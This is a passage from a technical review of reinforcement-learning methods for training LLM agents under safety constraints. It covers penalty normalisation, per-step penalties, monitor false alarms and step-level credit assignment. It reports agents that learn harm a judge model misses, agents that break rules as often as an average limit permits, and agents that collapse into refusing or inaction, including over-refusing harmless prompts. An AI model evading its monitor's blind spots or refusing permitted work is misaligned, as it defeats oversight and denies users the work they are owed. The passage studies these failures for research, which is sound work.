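Separate normalisation reduced departures from the drivable area from 11.3% to 7.2%, still seven times the target rate, but it also reduced progress somewhat. When the combined score was normalised instead, the multiplier for this rule rose almost to its maximum and the weight on progress fell almost to zero, yet training kept increasing progress. The algebra suggests that this happened because only progress varies in a group where every plan obeys the rules, so normalising the score restores the progress signal to full strength, however small its weight.

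GDPO recommends counting an easy reward only when the agent has also earned a harder one, because a model may otherwise pursue the easy reward however the two are weighted. The overall driving score in the second row applies a similar condition, counting progress only if the plan breaks no rule, but training on it left the model worse than before. If every plan in a group breaks some rule, they all score zero, and the model can't learn which was closest to acceptable. Such conditions probably work better when the agent already obeys the rule fairly often.

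On school mathematics problems, the models had to keep answers short while meeting targets for correctness and format. Separate normalisation raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% at 3 billion and from 73.1% to 88.7% at 7 billion. The correctness targets were 75%, 90% and 95%. The models met these targets on the training problems but not on the test problems, so meeting a target violation rate in training does not guarantee meeting it in use.

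Neither the driving nor the mathematics task involves a long series of actions with feedback from the environment.

### A monitor with the wrong average

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested the same idea on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers requests containing images. On harmful requests, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is a scorer's estimate that the response helps with the request. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without any benefit. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% after ordinary GRPO with no target rate. Normalising the penalty separately reduced harmful answers to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. An agent's task reward measures something other than safety, so the cancellation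 would usually be partial.

Reaching 4.8% also required correcting the scorer. Without the correction, separate normalisation reached only 7.6%. A second constraint limited refusals of harmless requests to 10%, and the scorer overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, which worked against the harm constraint, although the model refused only about 2% of harmless test requests. Han shows that if the scorer's average is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its limits, the true rate ends up at $d - b$ instead of the target rate $d$. About 200 labelled responses per question were enough to correct the average.

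Monitor errors are a serious difficulty when violations are rare. If the target violation rate is 0.1% of episodes and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes, the multiplier keeps rising even if the agent never breaks a rule. The agent can then bring it down only by avoiding whatever sets off the false alarms, which may include legitimate work. If the monitor instead misses half of the violations and raises no false alarms, the multiplier starts to fall once the true violation rate drops below 0.2%, twice the target.

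### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) normalises the task reward and safety penalty separately when training robot arms to finish a task without touching an obstacle. The policy trains inside a learned video model, which predicts the camera image after each action, so collisions during training cause no damage. A second network estimates the chance of contact at every control step. The safety penalty for an episode is the average of its 16 highest estimates, with a limit of 0.2.

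Averaging only the 16 riskiest steps prevents long episodes from diluting the cost of a brief contact. A contact that is certain to happen and lasts one step adds 1/16 to the cost regardless of episode length, whereas averaging over every step of a 470-step episode would reduce that to 1/470.

On the simulated tasks used for training, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method, SafeVLA. With obstacles in new positions, their rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 attempts safely and SafeVLA completed 18. On the suite with the longest tasks, which took about 470 control steps on average, SafeDojo completed 34% of attempts safely, the same as before reinforcement learning. Errors in the video model accumulate over an episode, so it may predict late contacts less reliably.

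These comparisons do not isolate the effect of separate normalisation, because the methods differ in many other ways and no variant combined reward and cost before normalising. On one task, safe success was 46% with a fixed multiplier and 48% with an adaptive one. The multiplier's starting value mattered far more. Safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

With rare violations, the multiplier's starting value would matter even more. SafeDojo used a step size of 0.05 and at most 100 updates. If the true violation rate were 0.5% and the target 0.1%, the multiplier would rise by only about 0.02 over 100 updates. A larger step size would make the multiplier jump whenever a batch contained a violation, since one violation in 64 episodes gives a measured rate of 1.6%.

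The robot could also meet the limit on predicted cost and still be unsafe. On the same task, the average cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but the robot hit an obstacle in 28% of test episodes.

### What an average allows

A target rate limits how often violations happen on average, but not what kind they are or which tasks they happen on. With a target of 1%, all the permitted violations could be database deletions. They could also all happen on the 1% of tasks where breaking the rule increases the task reward most. The gridworld agent shows that training may lead an agent to break the rule as often as the target permits if that helps with the task.

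Grading penalties by severity does not remove the problem if the constraint applies to their average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit of $\mu$ on average harm still allows harm above a level $\tau$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases whenever $\alpha\tau < \mu$. For instance, a limit of 0.01 allows one episode in 1,000 to cause harm of 9 if the rest cause none. They instead limit the fraction of cases above a chosen level of harm, but they applied this method to supervised fine-tuning, not to agents.

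Another option is to constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that a multiplier based on CVaR rises at least as fast as one based on the overall average. For yes-or-no costs, the gain is mostly a change of scale. If violations occur in 0.5% of episodes, the average over the worst 1% is 0.5, or 100 times the ordinary rate. With graded costs, CVaR gives more weight to severe harm, but a batch of 64 episodes contains, on average, less than one episode from the worst 1%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that none of these constraints is best in general, because each depends on estimates that may be unreliable, such as those of the tail.

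### The same advantage for all 60 steps

All of these methods set how strongly to penalise an episode, but none identifies the step that caused the violation. In the running example, with a weight of 1, the attempt that makes the deletion gets an advantage of −1.65, which applies equally to the deletion and the working bug fix. SafeDojo estimates the risk of every control step, but it merges the estimates into one cost and applies the resulting advantage to all the robot's actions. Li and Shi's RLVP also normalises its penalties separately from the task reward, but it applies each penalty to the step that broke the rule.

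## Penalising the step that broke the rule

To penalise a single step, the training code needs a check that runs on every action. The check can be a rule engine, which is ordinary code that compares each tool call and the history before it with a list of conditions. It can also be a judge model that reads the same material and returns a verdict. When an action fails the check, the training code subtracts a penalty from the advantage of the tokens the model wrote in that step. In its simplest form, the advantage of step $k$ in episode $i$ becomes

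$$A_{i,k} = A_i - \lambda\, v_{i,k}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage from the task reward, $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if step $k$ broke a rule and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a rule in the running example forbids deleting backups without the user's permission. The table compares a per-step penalty with the episode-level penalty of 1 discussed earlier.

| Training signal | Deletion at step 52 | Bug fix in the same attempt | Successes without a deletion |
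|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Penalty of 1 on the episode's score | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Penalty of 2 on step 52 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The per-step penalty has to exceed 1 here, because a smaller one would leave the deletion with a positive advantage. If the deleting attempt were the only success among the eight, the penalty would have to exceed 2.65.

Over many groups, where the penalty is placed matters less than it appears to in the table. With a constant divisor, an episode-level penalty already gives the deletion its full correction on average. Moving the penalty to step 52 therefore mainly removes the noise that the episode-level penalty adds at the other 59 steps. The task reward still adds noise at every step, and length averaging, if the code uses it, still reduces the deletion's weight.

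But if the agent's plan at step 2 made the deletion likely, a penalty confined to step 52 does not discourage such plans. The code can instead add the penalty to the return, so that it also counts against the 51 steps before the deletion but not the eight after it, though this brings back most of the noise.

Unlike a yes-or-no penalty on the episode, a per-step penalty also discourages repeated violations, because a second deletion costs as much as the first.

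### The RLVP recipe

Li and Shi's RLVP uses a rule engine to identify which tool calls to penalise. Besides the separate normalisation mentioned earlier, the method has three parts, each addressing a way that a penalty alone can fail.

One is a small bonus for the compliant action. An agent that reads a file before overwriting it gets the bonus on that step's tokens, so training pushes it towards the compliant action as well as away from the violation. Without the bonus, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.

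A small number of scripted demonstrations can also help, because assigning credit to a step can only reinforce behaviour that the agent sometimes tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent may write to a protected file only after reading an access-control file and requesting access. If it skips either step, the write reports success but does nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. With a single demonstration added to training, the agent succeeded on every held-out task.

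Training can phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably complies. On a set of file-handling tasks, agents that kept receiving them gradually became overcautious, and their episodes grew needlessly long. Phasing them out made no meaningful difference in theorem proving, where the credits rewarded real progress.

Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each method on TerminalBench, the benchmark of shell commands on which outcome training did badly. RLVP cut violations by 82%, from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Task success was about the same for both methods, but it was too low to show much about how far the penalties would lower the success rate of an agent that solves most of its tasks.

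As in Shen's tasks, the violations were very common, so the rule engine nearly always had something to penalise. Penalising the exact step that broke the rule does not supply more examples of a rare violation. Li and Shi similarly argue, more generally, that a dense signal helps when it varies within a group, as a penalty on frequently sampled bad actions does.

In another experiment, the outcome reward gave no signal because an 8-billion-parameter agent solved essentially none of the real software bugs it was given. With only the outcome reward, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. Productive actions rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other when it received credits for running tests and making checkable edits, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. The penalised behaviours also became rarer. Some of this change was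 built in, since the credits rewarded exactly these actions, and the agent still fixed no bugs. But the experiment shows that per-step signals can change an agent's behaviour even when every attempt fails.

### Did placement make the difference?

The drop in violations on TerminalBench could come from having any penalty at all, rather than from putting it on the right step. To separate the two, an experiment has to apply the same penalty to the whole episode in one group of runs and only to the step that broke the rule in another. Li and Shi's main ablation instead compares outcome training, versions that lack the credit or the demonstrations, and the full recipe. Only the full recipe reliably produced agents that were both compliant and successful.

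A smaller ablation by Li and Shi comes closer. It uses tasks with four chained stages of file operations. The untrained model completes about 8% of these tasks. The rules penalise overwriting a file the agent has not read or submitting a change it has not tested, and credit calls that meet an outstanding obligation. When Li and Shi added the same penalties and credits to the episode's single score, the agent needed about twice as many episodes to reach a given success rate.

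This is the best evidence on placement in their work, but it is indirect because it measures how fast the agent learned the task, not how often it broke the rules. The rules also describe the workflow the task requires, so following them leads to success, whereas not deleting a backup directory does not. Combining the signals into one score also removes their separate normalisation, which could explain part of the difference.

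### The inaction trap

Per-step penalties can make the inaction trap, which partly caught Yu's agent, more dangerous, because every additional action is another chance to lose points.

Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B to prove theorems, with a program checking each step. They penalised every step that the checker rejected and gave no other reward. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, since the surest way to avoid rejected steps is not to attempt the proof. When they added a credit for progress, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed. No run collapsed under three reward schemes that had no penalties.

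Li and Shi conclude that a penalty must be used alongside the outcome reward, never in place of it. Their results on airline customer service suggest that the choice of rules also matters. Training with generic rules, such as confirming with the customer before a risky call, collapsed within a handful of iterations, because an agent can avoid breaking the rule by making no risky calls. Training with rules from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not collapse. Li and Shi attribute the difference to whether following a rule helps the agent succeed at its task. However, they also phased out the airline-specific rules early, which could also explain the difference. If they are right, this is a problem for safety training, because many safety rules don't help with the task.

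Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give the most precise account of how such a collapse happens. They studied single questions, not agents. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$m = q - \lambda(1-q)$$

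which is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4.5$, an ideal agent would answer whenever it was at least 82% likely to be right and decline otherwise.

A model trained by gradient updates may instead stop answering even the questions it knows. If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers the model's tendency to answer any question, because the same weights handle them all. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B under these conditions and tracked 500 questions that it could answer. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would try fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. As a control, they removed the reward signal from only the difficult questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

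A common safeguard doesn't prevent this. Many training setups include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If the model answers with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and $v_0$ is the original value of $v$, the gradient for one question is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = p(1-p)\left[m - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the reward term and the pull towards the original model. As $p$ approaches zero, both vanish, and the model stays where it is. The collapse is also easy to miss on a training chart, because the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did eventually recover, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

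The same arithmetic applies to agents. The outcome-trained agent on TerminalBench solved about 12% of its tasks and committed 3.71 violations per episode. If solving a task earned 1 point and each violation were penalised in the same score, the agent would score higher by doing nothing once the penalty exceeded about 0.03 per violation. RLVP avoids this direct trade-off by normalising the penalties separately and giving credit for compliant actions.

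Some developers make the penalties smaller. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts, with rewards of 0.1 to 0.8 and several penalties that could apply at once. The model fell back on echoing familiar text. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend keeping the maximum combined penalty below half of the typical reward. This is an anecdote about a very small model, and the advice is risky for safety rules because, under Shen's condition, the penalty must exceed whatever the agent can gain by breaking the rule, which may be more than half the reward.

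### Rewarding each search query

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested step-level rewards on agents that can search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. Training mixed ordinary questions, scored for correctness, with harmful requests. On a harmful request, a judge model gave the final answer −1.5 if it was unsafe and 1 to 4 if it was safe, depending on how helpful it was. A bare refusal scored 1. The judge also classified every search query, and query number $t$ earned

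$$0.01 \times 0.9^{\,t-1} \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if safe} \\ -3.5 & \text{if unsafe} \end{cases}$$

Zhan and colleagues put each query's reward on its last token. They trained the agent with PPO, in which a token's advantage depends on the rewards that follow it, so a query's reward can influence the tokens leading up to it but not later ones.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests: the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, in that order. Helpfulness is the average score of the safe answers.

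| Training | Harmful outputs (%) | Requests on which it searched (%) | Helpfulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on ordinary questions only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 | 2.55 / 2.24 / 2.88 |
| Full SafeSearch | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 | 2.69 / 2.65 / 2.16 |
| Without the query reward | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 | 2.42 / 2.36 / 2.25 |
| Without the helpfulness score | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 | 1.81 / 1.70 / 1.45 |
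| Without either | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 | 1.84 / 1.61 / 1.38 |

Removing the query reward from the full method raised harmful outputs on all three sets, from 2.2% to 8.9% on the first. This is surprising because an unsafe first query lowers the score by only 0.035 points, while the final answer can change it by 5.5. But the effect is probably real, because Zhan and colleagues also tried other weights for the query reward, and every positive weight gave fewer harmful outputs and more helpful answers than a weight of zero.

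It is less clear that the reward works by making queries safer, because some of the benefit may come from searching less. Agents trained with it searched on 21.8% of the first set's requests instead of 41.9%, and agents that searched were generally more likely to produce harmful answers.

The last row further complicates the case for step-level rewards. An agent trained only on whether its final answer was safe did about as well as the full method on the first two sets and better on the third, largely by not searching and by refusing, as its low helpfulness scores show. Every safe answer earned 4 points, including a bare refusal, so refusing was an easy way to score well. Adding the query reward made this agent search more, and harmful outputs rose on two of the three sets.

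So the query reward helped most when the agent was also rewarded for being helpful. A single score for the final answer was enough to make the agent safe, but it also made the agent less useful. Even with the full method, the agent refused 12.1% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5.4% before training. Without the helpfulness score, it refused 27.3%.

None of these PPO runs isolates the effect of where the reward is placed, because removing the query reward also removes all the information about queries. A fair test would add up the same query rewards and give the total at the end of the episode. Zhan and colleagues also trained a GRPO version, which spread the query rewards over the whole episode if every token shared one advantage, as in plain GRPO. It produced harmful outputs on 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.6% of requests, about as few as the PPO version. The comparison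 is loose because the two versions also differed in the weight on safety and the strength of the KL penalty, but it does not suggest that precise placement was necessary.

With at most three searches, placement can make little difference. The method would also need changes before it could penalise a late violation. Its formula gives zero after the third query, and even if it were extended, the discount of 0.9 per query would shrink a penalty on the 52nd query to less than 0.5% of its size on the first.

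### False alarms over 60 steps

A check that runs on every step has many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step of a clean 60-step episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

How much this matters depends on what the training code does with the flags. Suppose the judge detects a real violation with probability $d$ and flags a clean step with probability $f$. If any flag triggers one penalty on the whole episode of $n$ steps, then committing the violation raises the chance of a penalty by only

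$$(d - f)(1 - f)^{n-1}$$

because the agent may receive the penalty anyway. With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, this is about 0.49 for 60 steps and 0.27 for 120. If each flag affects only its own step, the difference stays at $d - f = 0.89$, however long the episode is. This is a real advantage of per-step penalties, and it grows with episode length.

False alarms can still far outnumber real ones. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a deletion. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, with 60,000 steps in total, the judge then produces about 600 false alarms for one real violation. Random false alarms would mostly add noise because their effects would average out, but judges' mistakes tend to follow patterns. A judge that often flags harmless uses of the delete command would teach the agent to avoid the command, even when the user has asked for it.

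False alarms alone can also create an inaction trap. With a penalty of 2 per flag, a clean 60-step episode loses an average of 1.2 points. An agent that passes half its tasks earns an average of 0.5 points, so if task rewards and penalties are combined into one score, it would do better to stop immediately. Applying each penalty only to the flagged step removes the incentive to end the episode early, but the agent still has an incentive to avoid whatever triggers the judge.

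An error rate of 1% per step is optimistic. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check tool calls before they run. The model classified 95.7% of steps correctly in one test set and 73.8% in another. GPT-5.4 scored 93.9% and 68.8%, though newer models may do better. These figures combine false alarms with missed violations, so they don't isolate the false-alarm rate. But even a false-alarm rate of 4% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 91% of clean 60-step episodes.

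Zheng and colleagues found that some guard models block too many harmless actions, while others miss too many dangerous ones. To stop their guard model, StepGuard, from treating a tool as dangerous in itself, they generated training episodes in which the same tools appear in harmless work. They also generated groups of episodes that are identical up to the risky step and then diverge, so that the model has to judge the action rather than its surroundings. When StepGuard blocked actions for an agent at run time, the average success rate of attacks fell by 77.3%, while task performance fell by 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues did not use StepGuard's verdicts to train the agent.

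Raising the alarm threshold may do little to reduce the share of false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from existing safety monitors that assess whole episodes. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe episodes, depending on the monitor and dataset. True and false alarms had similar risk scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. The share of false alarms would be even higher in training data where violations are much rarer than in such test sets.

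### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning also selects for behaviour that a judge fails to penalise, whether or not it is safe. There is a hint of this in *SafeSearch*, where Zhan and colleagues used the same judge model for the rewards and the main results. That judge agreed with human safety labels on 89.1% of 192 outputs. They then rescored the agents with a stronger judge, which agreed on 94.3%.

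| 7-billion-parameter model | Harmful outputs, original judge (%) | Harmful outputs, stronger judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on ordinary questions only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 34.5 / 40.6 / 91.5 |
| Full SafeSearch | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 7.2 / 5.9 / 15.7 |

The two judges gave nearly the same results for the agent trained without a safety reward. But when the agent was trained against the original judge, the stronger judge flagged three to 30 times as many harmful outputs as the original did. This would be expected if training removed more of the harm that the original judge could detect than of the harm it missed. Safety training still greatly reduced harmful outputs by either judge's measure. However, Zhan and colleagues did not report the stronger judge's scores for the versions without the query reward, so the estimate of that reward's benefit relies on the original judge.

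Li and Shi argue that penalties should come from fixed rules for this reason. In a customer-service task, they compared a rule engine with a critic, a copy of the agent's 1.7-billion-parameter model used to judge the agent's actions. The critic caught every violation the rules caught, and 94% of its flags were correct. Yet agents trained on its verdicts averaged about 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while those trained on the rules averaged 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate. Li and Shi blame the 6% of flags that were wrong. They could rule out changes in the critic during training as the cause, because using a frozen copy made no difference.

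That explanation is tentative. They describe the rules as decisive in every run, but one perfect run and two complete failures would produce the reported success rate of 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. The comparison supports fixed rules only weakly because the results vary so much.

The critic's blind spots may matter more for late violations. When Li and Shi asked models to review their own episodes, the models noticed violations that were obvious from the action itself but almost never those that depended on the record of earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without having read it. Neither giving them the rules nor using a larger model helped. A rule engine can keep a list of the files the agent has read and check it at step 52 as easily as at step 2.

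However, someone has to write fixed rules, and Li and Shi wrote most of theirs by hand. On the chained file tasks, three general rules worked almost as well, using only the environment's error codes and a label on each tool for whether it observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. But rules like these can't capture what the user wants. Deleting the backup directory is a violation if the agent is tidying up, but correct if the user asked for old backups to be deleted. On the airline tasks, rules could establish whether a booking change was allowed but not whether the customer had requested it. Training with them never beat training on the outcome alone.

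### Harm without a single bad step

Some violations have no obvious step to penalise. An agent might read a list of customers at step 10, copy part of it into a report at step 25 and send the report to an outside contractor at step 52. Each action could be acceptable in a different episode. According to *TRACE*, a method that condenses long episodes for a safety judge, the risk in most missed violations lay in how the steps connect rather than in any one step. Examples include information that reaches an unauthorised recipient and instructions that enter through a tool's output.

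In the customer example, a judge with access to the full history could penalise the final message, but that step may not be the best one to penalise. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in an unsafe episode: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. If the agent schedules the report at step 52 for delivery after step 58, it breaks the rule at step 52 but can still cancel during the next six steps. A penalty on step 52 alone gives it no reason to cancel.

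Gu and colleagues use these steps to train a monitor rather than the acting agent. Before the risk is visible, the monitor earns a point for letting the agent continue. Once the risk is visible, it earns more for asking a question than for stopping the agent, and at the last preventable step it earns a point only for stopping. They compare each response only with other responses to the same history, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier correct decision. A similar schedule could reward an acting agent for checking with the user at step 51 or cancelling the delivery at step 58, but it would require labels for all three steps in every unsafe episode. Gu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to produce their labels.

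When harm builds up gradually, even these labels may not fit. Suppose an agent reveals one harmless detail about a customer in each of ten messages, and together the details identify the person. Penalising only the tenth message would teach the agent to stop at nine. The training code could instead penalise each message by how much it increases the total risk, so that the penalties add up to the harm of the whole episode, but this requires a reliable measure of risk after every step. Without one, a judge that compares whole episodes, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, can still penalise the combination, but every step then shares the penalty again.

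## Computing an advantage for each step

A per-step penalty marks the step at which a check detected harm. A step-level advantage estimates how much each decision changed the expected result:

$$A(s_k, a_k) = Q(s_k, a_k) - V(s_k)$$

$V(s_k)$ is the average score the agent goes on to earn from situation $s_k$, and $Q(s_k, a_k)$ is the average if it takes action $a_k$ there. Suppose that deleting the backup directory in the running example subtracts 1 point from the score, and that the agent starts with a 1% chance of doing so. Its plan at step 2 to clear out old files raises the chance to 30%, its choices in steps 3 to 51 raise it to 50%, and the agent deletes the directory at step 52.

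| Steps | Chance of a deletion, before and after | True advantage | Per-step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at step 2 | 1% → 30% | −0.29 | 0 |
| Steps 3 to 51 together | 30% → 50% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Deletion at step 52 | 50% → 100% | −0.50 | −1 |
| Steps 53 to 60 | 100% → 100% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage discourages the plan as well as the deletion. But these probabilities are unknown during training, so the code has to estimate them from a few attempts.

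### Counting only what comes later

The simplest estimate is the undiscounted return from each step onward, $G_k$. If the deletion incurs a penalty of 1 at step 52, steps 1 to 52 each still receive the full −1, but steps 53 to 60 receive none of it. Excluding those later steps makes the estimate less noisy than an episode-level penalty.

That benefit is small for a late violation. Leaving the last eight steps out of the penalty reduces the noise from about 7.7 times the deletion's gradient to $\sqrt{51} \approx 7.1$ times. If the deletion came at step 5, only four other steps would receive the penalty, and the ratio would fall to 2. The monitor also has to report when the violation happened, because if it gives only one verdict at the end, every step's return includes the penalty and the noise stays the same.

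### Rewards for individual turns

In work that first appeared in May 2025, Wei and colleagues extended GRPO to tasks where each turn earns its own reward. Their method samples $G$ outputs from the same point and normalises the rewards $R^I$ for turn $k$ within that group:

$$A^I_{i,k} = \frac{R^I_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(R^I_{1,k}, \dots, R^I_{G,k})}{\mathrm{std}(R^I_{1,k}, \dots, R^I_{G,k})}$$

It then adds up the current and later advantages, including the outcome advantage $A^O_i$, for an episode of $K$ turns:

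$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k} A^O_i$$

The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later turns. Every token of turn $k$ receives $A_{i,k}$.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. Its answers exactly matched the reference 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% when the training code added the same rewards into one score per episode. When training rewarded only the final answer, the agent stopped making working search calls and got nothing right. Comparing the first two versions tests placement more directly than the SafeSearch ablation does, because both had the same information, although the separate normalisation may explain part of the gain.

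The method does not scale to long episodes. Comparing $G$ outputs at every turn of a $K$-turn episode takes $G^{K-1}$ attempts, or about $10^{53}$ when $G = 8$ and $K = 60$. All attempts must also have the same number of turns.

The PPO version avoids this by using a critic's predictions $V_t$. It places each turn's reward on the turn's last token and computes

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

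where $\lambda$ is again the setting of Generalized Advantage Estimation. On seven question-answering datasets, with at most four turns per episode, average accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 43.2% for PPO on the outcome alone. Training was also more stable. A variant that split each episode into separate single-turn training examples reached only 29.3%, and agents trained this way often earned high turn scores but gave wrong answers. Safety scores detached from the rest of the episode could have a similar effect, producing an agent that is careful at every step and doesn't finish the job.

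### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a cheaper source of comparisons. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page or room. Their method, GiGPO, collects all visits to a state $s$ and compares the returns that followed:

$$A^S_{i,k} = \frac{G_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}_s(G)}{\mathrm{std}_s(G)}, \qquad A_{i,k} = A^E_i + \omega A^S_{i,k}$$

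The mean and standard deviation are computed over the visits to $s$, $A^E_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the episode, and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 1 in the paper. A variant skips the division by the standard deviation. The comparison needs no critic or extra attempts.

Suppose a deletion subtracts 1 point from the reward, so the attempt that contains it has an episode-level advantage of −0.77. The step-level advantage that GiGPO adds depends on how many clean, successful attempts reached the state in which the agent deleted the directory.

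| Clean successes that reached the same state | Step advantage of the deletion | Total for the deletion | Total for a step with no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 | −1.73 | −2.51 | −0.77 |

If the only other attempt to reach that state left the backups alone but failed the tests, the step advantage would be 0, because failing without a violation and passing with the violation penalty both score 0. Comparing violations separately from task rewards would avoid this.

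Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant without the division had a success rate 13.3 points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 10.6 points higher on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points. These improvements are large, but they are in task success, and the rewards did not include safety.

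### Why late steps are the hard case

By step 52, there may be nothing to compare the deletion with. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance at each step of leaving the common path for good. On average, about 6.5 of eight attempts would still be on that path at step 5, but only 0.6 at step 52. The deletion would then usually be alone in its group, so its return would equal the group's mean and its step advantage would be zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method falls back to GRPO when no state repeats.

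How often this happens depends on the environment as well as on length. ALFWorld has a limited number of rooms and objects, and agents keep returning to them. In Feng and colleagues' training run, groups of one made up less than 35% of all groups. *PGPO* (2026), which refines the method, counts actions instead of groups. It reports that only 3.2% of actions on ALFWorld had no comparison, while 59% belonged to groups of 16 or more. Each task had eight attempts, so a group that large can form only if at least one attempt visits the same state more than once. A code repository changes with every edit, so its states probably recur much less often.

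AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, is closer to that case. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) matched states there by the exact text that the apps' interfaces returned. GiGPO completed 25.7% of tasks and GRPO 24.8%, so GiGPO lost nearly all of the lead it had on ALFWorld. The paper's own method completed 27.6%. It values a state by averaging the returns of all visits to it, and credits an action with the value of the next state minus that of the current one. But if only one attempt visits a series of states and there is no discounting, those states all have the same value, so every step between them gets the same credit.

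Looser matching would produce larger groups. *PGPO* tried grouping states whose text was at least 90% similar, which worked on ALFWorld. Looser matching is riskier for safety, because two directory listings can be 90% similar and differ only in whether a second copy of the backups exists.

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that even attempts in exactly the same current state can have different histories, which biases the comparison. For example, the user may have approved the deletion 30 steps earlier in only one of the attempts. The paper's method, HGPO, forms several groups that account for different amounts of history and combines their advantages with different weights. Matching more history makes the groups smaller, which is a particular problem late in an episode.

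Zhang proves the stronger result that, if the outcome depends on something the text does not show, it can be impossible to tell from the text, the action and the outcome whether the action deserves positive or negative credit. Restoring a saved copy of the environment and trying another action from there avoids this problem but requires running extra branches.

### Rare actions that happen to succeed

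When attempts do share a state, the comparison may rest on too little evidence. In an example from *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and succeeds. Without discounting, GiGPO gives B an advantage of +0.38 and the seven uses of A an average of −0.05, so B ranks above A on the basis of a single attempt.

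The share of repeated states with this kind of lopsided evidence grew from 9% to 28% during training, as the agent came to repeat the same actions and tried others only occasionally. A rare violation is one of these rarely tried actions. If the agent deletes the backups once, and the tests pass and no monitor flags it, the deletion may get more credit than leaving the backups alone.

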